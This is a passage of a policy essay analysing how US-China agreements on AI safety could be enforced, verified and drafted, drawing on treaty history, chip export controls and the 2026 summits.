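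Public exposure can help enforce any kind of promise, even one that isn't legally binding. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA scientists had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, which they should have destroyed five years earlier under President Nixon's orders. Those orders were a policy decision that no court was enforcing, but the disclosure still embarrassed the agency. The Soviet Union hid its far larger biological weapons programme for much longer.

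But people can expose a broken promise only if they know what the government promised. Since 2022 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to send Congress the text of binding deals and important non-binding ones, and to publish most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes two gaps. The law exempts non-binding deals made under the authorities of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and it doesn't clearly require officials to write down oral non-binding deals. The pledge Bessent described after Shenzhen, which was apparently oral and concerned the military, could fall into both gaps.

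The government often misses the law's deadlines too. Molly Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, reports that congressional auditors checked 311 agreements and found that nearly a third had reached Congress late. The publisher of Lawfare has sued the State Department over agreements published late or not at all, and in August 2026 a judge let the case proceed. A court may therefore order the government to publish a non-binding agreement, even though courts can't enforce the agreement itself.

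US federal law protects whistleblowers who report illegal conduct or a serious danger to the public, but breaking a political commitment isn't illegal in itself. An official who reveals classified evidence to a newspaper risks prison whether or not the agreement was binding. California's SB 53 gives some protection to AI company employees who report catastrophic risks, but this would help only if breaking the agreement also created such a risk.

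Private companies weaken the critics' argument more than they support it. A promise from Trump to Xi doesn't oblige American companies to do anything. Washington would need a law that lets it force them, and they could challenge the order. When it has such a law, Washington can act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a vaguely worded letter to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. Without such a law, the United States could break its word because a company refused to cooperate.

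### Voters and other audiences

In political science, an *audience cost* is the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down from a public threat or promise. Audience costs should make a democracy's promises more credible, because voters can remove a leader who breaks one. But powerful insiders can also punish an autocrat, and ordinary citizens in an autocracy may disapprove too.

Two sets of experiments have tested how the Chinese public reacts when the government doesn't follow through on what it says. Li and Chen (2021) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and found that empty threats and commitments drew substantial disapproval of the government. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding people of real events. Citizens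 disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing.

Chinese leaders therefore seem to have more to lose by breaking a clear public promise than a vague one. But the experiments measured people's opinions, and an unpopular Chinese leader doesn't face an election. The people surveyed also knew what their government had said and done, but they would probably never hear that it had hidden an AI incident. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China either, and some would welcome it.

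### What Beijing can and can't impose

The Communist Party controls China's courts and regulators, so no judge is likely to make the leadership keep a promise to Washington. Journalists can't do much either. Lawfare reports that Chinese censors have removed articles whose writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". Companies volunteer little information, and only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in a September column carried by Jewish World Review.

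China's leadership can impose what it wants very fast. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going ahead with what would have been the largest initial public offering ever. In August 2021 they limited children to three hours of online games a week, with two days' notice. AI companies already need clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer chatbots to the public. According to the Asia Society, Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides, has a senior role in the party commission above that agency. An American president has no comparable way to keep a model off the market. The review process that Trump ordered in June gives the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before release, but companies join voluntarily.

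However, provincial officials don't always carry out Beijing's orders. After the central government launched a campaign against air pollution in 2013, local officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. Compliance improved only when Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. The same could happen with AI. Local leaders want growth and prestige, so officials in a province with one famous AI company, such as iFlytek in Anhui, might warn the company before an inspection or help it make a safety report look better.

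Companies can evade rules without local help. A company facing a limit on computing power could train several smaller models, each below the limit, and then combine them. Internal controls may not stop this. In 2023 security researchers found that the shopping app Pinduoduo had exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rival apps, which the company's own oversight had evidently failed to prevent. American companies might try similar tricks, but they would face a greater risk of lawsuits and leaks.

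A Chinese breach might mean that Beijing was lying, or that a province had ignored its orders. If Beijing means to comply, it may welcome help in checking its provinces. China's civil nuclear industry is a hopeful precedent. Its regulators aren't independent of the party, but they are technically competent and work alongside international inspectors. An AI agreement might work if it relied on competent officials and outside checks, but would probably fail if it relied on an independent Chinese regulator.

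### American promises and the next president

Chinese officials could complain that American promises last only until the next election, as several other governments already have. In 2021 Biden told Congress that foreign leaders kept saying to him, "We see America is back, but for how long?" *America Is Back—but for How Long?* (Myrick 2021) reports that the first Trump administration left or seriously challenged more than a dozen international agreements and institutions.

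The Iran nuclear deal is the clearest example. Barack Obama agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Trump left the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that both administrations treated the deal as a non-binding political commitment. If they were right, no law prevented Trump from leaving. Some lawyers thought a United Nations resolution had made parts of the deal binding, but this made no practical difference. In June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum with Iran, which the State Department also reported as non-binding.

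The Paris climate agreement had more legal force and lasted slightly longer. The Obama administration joined it as an executive agreement, without asking the Senate. Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would leave, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020. Biden then rejoined by sending a letter, as e-mc2.gr's *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties* explains. The waiting period gave other countries time to adjust and limited the first withdrawal to a few months. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office.

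A treaty doesn't necessarily last either. Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* includes the US exit from the Senate-approved treaty on intermediate-range missiles among the withdrawals announced since 2017. Washington had accused Russia of violating that treaty, so the exit wasn't capricious.

AI diplomacy has already had the same problem. The 2024 Geneva channel and the State Department office that helped run it didn't survive the change of president, according to the Asia Society.

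Myrick argues that political polarisation makes this worse. She says in IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* that presidents who can't win two thirds of the Senate instead make executive agreements and political commitments, which their successors can drop more easily. In a book described by Duke University (2025), she draws on cross-national data, public opinion experiments and interviews with policymakers, and concludes that polarisation has made the United States a less reliable ally and a less credible adversary.

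Suppose each presidential election has a 50% chance of changing the party in power, and a president from the other party would drop an AI agreement 40% of the time. The agreement then has a 20% chance of ending at each election and a 64% chance of surviving two. A Chinese planner who expects this has less reason to invest in compliance. If cheating is advantageous, the planner also has more reason to cheat now, because the future cooperation it would jeopardize may end anyway.

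### Do democracies keep their word?

Most of the research concerns military alliances. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. When a new leader came to power with different supporters from the last one, non-democracies were more likely to leave alliances early, but democracies were not.

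*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the work to United Nations votes, economic sanctions and trade, using data on every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as consistent as other countries, and often more so, except on trade. There, new leaders with different supporters from their predecessors changed policy in democracies and non-democracies alike.

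*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) gives two reasons for this consistency. Democratic leaders need so many supporters that one leader's voters overlap with the next one's, and legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct leaders who still want change. Trump complained constantly about NATO in his first term but didn't leave, and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. Mattes worries that polarisation may weaken both effects.

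Other researchers doubt that democracy itself makes alliances more reliable. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, point out that alliances between democracies may last longer because democracies choose to formalise different relationships, not because they keep promises better. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, find that reliability depends on the strategic situation and opportunities to break the promise rather than on domestic institutions.

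Chyzh (2014) divided autocracies into types and found that most had constraints like those that make democracies credible. The exception was "bossism", in which one person dominates a ruling party. China is hard to classify because it has a strong party, but power is increasingly concentrated in Xi, who abolished presidential term limits in 2018. His long rule may make Chinese policy steadier while he is in power but less predictable afterward.

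None of these studies tested a secret promise between rivals about a fast-moving technology. Allies usually want each other to succeed, and leaving an alliance is hard to hide. The research gives little support to the idea that democracies are generally more likely to keep agreements, or that autocracies can't keep them. Nieman and Gibler's finding is probably the most relevant, because it points to what each side could gain by cheating and whether it could get away with it.

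Schmid's *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* proposes to test this more directly by asking 2,000 senior officials in ten countries which hypothetical treaties they would want to follow. Schmid predicts, but has not yet shown, that officials in democracies and autocracies will agree more about technical rules than about political reforms. If he is right, an incident channel would be easier to agree on than an agreement that touched on censorship.

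### China's record

Dodge and Hochberg say China has a "consistent history" of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. As an example, they cite an article about the American telecoms company Lucent. They don't count how often China has complied or compare its record with anyone else's.

In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It bought less than 60% of the promised total, not even matching its purchases before the trade war. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but surely not all of it. But China scrapped its quotas on rare earth exports within months after World Trade Organization judges ruled against them in 2014. When an international tribunal rejected most of its claims in the South China Sea in 2016, however, China ignored the ruling.

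These cases suggest that China complies when complying means giving up little and the breach is public, and refuses when it thinks a core interest is at stake. The 2015 cyber pledge, which China seems to have kept for a while and then broken, doesn't contradict this. But three or four cases are too few to show how often China complies. Even a complete list of disputes would be a biased sample, because other governments complain mainly about breaches they can see and think they can prove.

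### Where the gap matters

An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch would bind the United States more than China, but this does the United States almost no harm because it doesn't want an automatic launch system. Congress has put human control into American law, while China's nuclear command answers only to the party. A secret American system would also need money from Congress and work from contractors, so it would be harder to hide than a Chinese one.

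American openness gives the United States more reason than China to report incidents. In the earlier example of an AI agent that attacks the other country, the sender loses 8 by giving a warning and 15 times the chance of discovery by staying silent. If a free press and talkative employees raise that chance to 80% for American incidents, the expected loss from silence is 12, and the United States should send the warning. If the chance is only 30% for Chinese incidents, the expected loss is 4.5, and China may prefer to say nothing. The channel would then carry mostly American reports, which would annoy Congress, but the United States would still be better off sending them.

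An agreement to limit biological misuse could bind China more than the United States. Beijing could order its companies not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, and the Cyberspace Administration could enforce the order. An American company might challenge such an order in court, arguing that publishing weights is protected speech, as cryptographers argued with some success about encryption code in the 1990s. Washington could then fail to keep its promise. The weak point in China's compliance would be a local government that protected a favoured company, but anyone could see a model published online.

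### Drafting around the gap

The simplest precaution is to give a promise no more legal force than it needs. A statement about nuclear launch, for example, doesn't need a treaty. But the promise should be in writing, and the State Department should report the text to Congress even if the subject is military, as it has already done for a multinational political understanding on military AI.

Negotiators sometimes have good reasons to want a binding agreement. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists the use of domestic courts, the damage a breach does to a country's reputation and the wish to signal commitment. A law that made American companies report AI incidents would also reassure Beijing that the duty would outlast one president. If the law restricted something the United States would want back after a Chinese breach, Congress could let the president suspend that part as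 soon as he certified the breach. In the earlier example, this would cut the break-even chance from 60% to about 23%. Congress should require the president to publish reasons for any suspension, or a president could use the power just to undo a predecessor's work.

Safeguards that protect Americans whatever China does, such as the screening of DNA orders, shouldn't lapse in this way.

The agreement could also require each government to publish its implementing rule before the other's takes effect. For China, this should be an order from a central body with power over companies, rather than a statement by the foreign ministry. The agreement should count a breach by a province or a company as a breach by the country, and give the government a short period to correct it. Beijing could then send inspectors without admitting bad faith, and Washington would have the same chance to deal with a company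 that refused to cooperate.

Duties should cover what the other side can observe, such as whether a company has published a model or whether a duty officer answered a call within 30 minutes. American judges and Chinese party secretaries have very different powers, but those powers don't affect whether a caller can tell that nobody answered.

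## What an agreement can cost when nobody cheats

Careful drafting can protect a government from a partner that cheats, but a government can also lose from an agreement that both sides keep. The break-even formula excludes this possibility because it applies only when Bc, the gain from joint compliance, is positive. Bc can turn negative if a government gives up more than its partner's promise is worth, if modest talks lead it to accept limits it never wanted, or if the agreement makes it careless.

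### Paying for what the other side would do anyway

Suppose a Chinese promise to test AI models for biological risks is worth 6 units to the United States, and China asks in return for looser chip export controls, which would leave the United States 4 units worse off. The deal is worth 2 units to the United States if China would not have run the tests otherwise. If there is an 80% chance that China would have run them anyway, the promise adds only 1.2 units on average, so the United States loses 2.8 even though China keeps its promise. The United States gains from the deal only if that chance is below one third.

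The safety steps that require the least trust are the ones a government already wants to take, so they are the worst ones to exchange for concessions. Offering concessions also gives Beijing a reason to delay its next safety step until someone makes an offer. And if the United States exported chips in exchange for safety testing, it could not recall them if China stopped testing the next year.

Sheehan says Washington should walk away from such a trade, and that it wouldn't improve safety much anyway. The problem keeps changing as models improve, so a government has to want to solve it. A government that acts only as a concession will do the minimum.

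Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes other specialists' disagreement about whether to link chip controls to AI safety. McGuire, the former White House official, thinks China sees America's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would close the gap in AI. He would combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact, since they haven't stopped China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant, warns that publicly blaming China's progress on loopholes and theft will make technical talks harder.

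In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) also favours looser controls. He argues that Beijing doesn't want to depend on American chips, because Washington could cut them off, and that the controls only speed up China's push to make its own. If he is right, though, an offer of more chips won't get much from Beijing in return.

Mallaby's idea makes more sense for something China would never do for its own reasons, such as letting inspectors into its data centres. A large concession might be a fair exchange for that, provided the United States could withdraw it.

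### Chips and the 2026 summits

In September, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks in Manhattan excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, Stanciuc reports. Later that week Greer called the most advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology", according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026).

Beijing has been less careful to separate them. In October, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke such measures, and in the same sentence hoped it would "make good use" of the AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The ministry didn't offer a deal, but an American negotiator could easily have thought it was hinting at one.

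Then, days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department announced a rule against a common way around the chip controls, in which Chinese companies rent time in other countries on the best American chips, which they can't import. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

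The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). China resented this rule more than any other that month, yet the Treasury also leads the AI dialogue and wants China's cooperation on safety.

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. They hugged briefly at the airport and sounded upbeat (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). The day after the meeting, Bessent announced the understanding on military AI.

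Washington therefore didn't have to loosen its chip controls to keep China in the talks. This is only one case, and it produced an unwritten pledge that required little of Beijing. China might be less accommodating if the United States asked for something difficult.

A government can also make concessions that nobody asked for. In November Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed chip restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024. If Trump was right, the United States delayed the restrictions to preserve good relations and got no specific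 promise in return.

The temptation to bargain over chip controls in the AI talks will grow this winter. The truce in the two countries' trade war ends on 10 January 2027, and public comments on the chip rule close on 19 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February to get a licence. The simplest protection is to have different officials handle the AI talks and the chip controls, on separate schedules, and to give the AI negotiators no say over enforcement.

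Greer said the two countries had agreed in trade talks to leave certain goods, including farm products and medical devices, out of future trade disputes. They could agree in the same way to keep the AI incident channel open whatever happens over tariffs or chips. China suspended climate talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so this promise might not hold, but the United States would lose nothing by making it.

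### R Street's case for talking without signing

A week before the May summit, the R Street Institute welcomed the prospect of talks but argued against signing anything. It objects to enforceable limits but thinks continuous dialogue can help manage AI risks. It names shared concerns, crisis channels and military AI as good subjects. None of these would constrain American AI development.

R Street fears that productive talks can "drift into binding constraints". These would hurt an honest country if its partner openly withdrew, as Japan did from the Washington Naval Treaty, or secretly cheated, as the Soviet Union did on the Biological Weapons Convention. R Street blames both failures on poor verification and how little a country lost by defecting. It thinks both problems would be worse for AI, which has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. It was also uneasy about the Treasury leading the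 American side, since finance officials might negotiate formal commitments that "look like deliverables from a summit".

Each of the three summits in 2026 added a promise on AI, and officials will be under pressure to produce something new at the next one. But none of these promises limits what American companies may build. A president or Congress would have to impose such a limit deliberately, and the companies would surely notice and object.

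R Street's advice would also rule out limits that inspectors could check. R Street may be right that no such limit is available today, but that is a reason to work on verification before signing rather than to refuse every future agreement.

### Did the naval treaty leave its members worse off?

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of each member's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers:

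| Country | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons, and its members mostly stopped building them for ten years. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. R Street argues that this favoured Japan, because the other navies had by then reorganised themselves around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

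The treaty should be compared with a naval race that had no limits from the start. The Americans gave up many ships. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the Washington Naval Conference by offering to scrap 30, about 846,000 tons in all, half of them still under construction. If Congress had paid to complete the unfinished ships, the United States might have had a much larger lead over Japan than the five-to-three ratio the treaty set.

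But Congress wanted to cut spending, while Japan was building warships intensively and spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. If the United States had slowed down while Japan continued, Japan could have ended up with more than 60% of American naval strength. Extra battleships from the early 1920s also probably would not have been much use against the aircraft of 1941.

The treaty wasn't what held the Americans back in other kinds of ship. At the end of 1934 they had about 92,000 tons of aircraft carriers in service, well below their limit of 135,000. Congress did not pass a law to build the navy up to its treaty limits until that March, nine months before Japan gave notice.

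Leaving the treaty helped Japan for a while. It built the battleship Yamato at about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. But in 1940 Congress approved another 1.3 million tons of warships, about two and a half times America's capital ship allowance under the treaty. Japanese planners expected their fleet to be about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941 and only about 30% by 1944. The treaty had given Japan a better ratio than it could keep in an arms race. Japan's brief advantage gave its leaders a reason to attack before it disappeared.

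The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did some lasting damage to the countries that kept it. With few orders for battleships, British makers of guns and armour closed plants or lost skilled workers, which slowed rearmament in the late 1930s. The Americans designed their first new battleships to withstand 14-inch shells because they expected a later treaty to ban larger guns, but Japan refused to accept that ban. The 1922 treaty also stopped the United States from fortifying Guam and the Philippines. Yet in 1939, more than two years after this restriction ended, the House of Representatives refused to spend $5 million on Guam's harbour.

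The treaty probably didn't leave the United States worse off than an unrestricted race would have. This is less clear for Britain, which lost more of its industry but could hardly have afforded a race with the Americans. Japan announced that it was leaving the treaty, so poor verification doesn't explain the treaty's collapse.

R Street's example is more useful as a warning about notice periods. Two years' notice of withdrawal was adequate when a battleship took three or four years to build, but a government that had held back its AI companies could fall badly behind in six months.

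### Short terms and a list of what is not limited

The naval treaty ran for almost 15 years before any country could leave. An AI agreement could expire after one year unless both governments renewed it, with a review after six months. Officials would then have to defend each renewal rather than let an old limit continue by default. Companies would also be less likely to close research programmes or dismiss specialists over a rule that might expire within a year.

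Short terms have a drawback in a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides know that the agreement will end for good in December, neither can later punish the other for cheating that month, so both will cheat. Expecting this, they have no reason to comply in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The chance of renewal weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. An agreement that each side wants to keep anyway avoids this problem, so a one-year term suits an incident channel better than a pause in AI development.

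The text should also state what it does not limit, in a sentence such as "Nothing in this statement limits the development of AI, military research or either government's export controls." If Beijing refused to include export controls, Washington could publish that part in its own statement on the same day. A later negotiator could still agree to a limit, but would have to contradict a published sentence.

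### Whether agreements make governments relax

A summit statement can also do harm by making people think someone has dealt with the problem. Suppose a law requiring safety tests would be worth 10 to the United States, and a joint statement with China is worth 1. If the statement makes Congress more than 10 percentage points less likely to pass the law, it does more harm than good.

In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) similarly fears that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder" at which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. But he is criticizing what the leaders failed to do, and they might have done no more without the ceremony.

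Past arms control gives mixed evidence. US Navy spending fell from about $650 million in the year to June 1921 to about $330 million two years later. The 1922 naval treaty explains part of the drop, but saving money was one of its purposes, and spending had already fallen from about $2 billion in 1919 as the country demobilised. After the 1972 missile agreement, inflation-adjusted US military spending fell for several years, mostly because the United States was leaving Vietnam.

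Some agreements increased spending on new weapons, which can happen when critics demand expensive weapons in exchange for accepting an agreement. In 1972 the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that his support for the missile agreement depended on money for programmes such as the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also put conditions on their support for the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States had to keep testing underground, maintain its laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and get better at detecting Soviet ones. Days after the treaty took effect, the United States launched its first Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space. Vigilance faded only over years, as later governments let the readiness to test in the atmosphere decline.

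The Biological Weapons Convention remains the most likely case of false reassurance. In general, agreements seem to make governments relax when nobody is required to keep watching the other side, and much less when the law requires monitoring or the military insists on it.

So far the AI agreements haven't made Washington noticeably less suspicious of China. It banned Chinese AI from civilian agencies within a month of agreeing to the incident channel, and tightened chip controls a month after that. Talks can also help intelligence officers. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, according to former American officials, talks offer insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

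Domestic safeguards are more vulnerable, because a government can stay very suspicious of a rival while doing little about accidents in its own laboratories. A company that opposed mandatory testing could cite the dialogue and tell Congress that the two presidents were already dealing with the issue.

The 1963 conditions suggest a remedy. When the United States next signs an AI statement with China, the president could publish accompanying domestic measures, such as a federal duty to report AI incidents and more money for the government's model testers. Intelligence agencies could report to Congress every six months on whether China is doing what it said it would. The agencies should also say which dangers the agreement doesn't cover, so that nobody cites the agreement as a reason to ignore those dangers.
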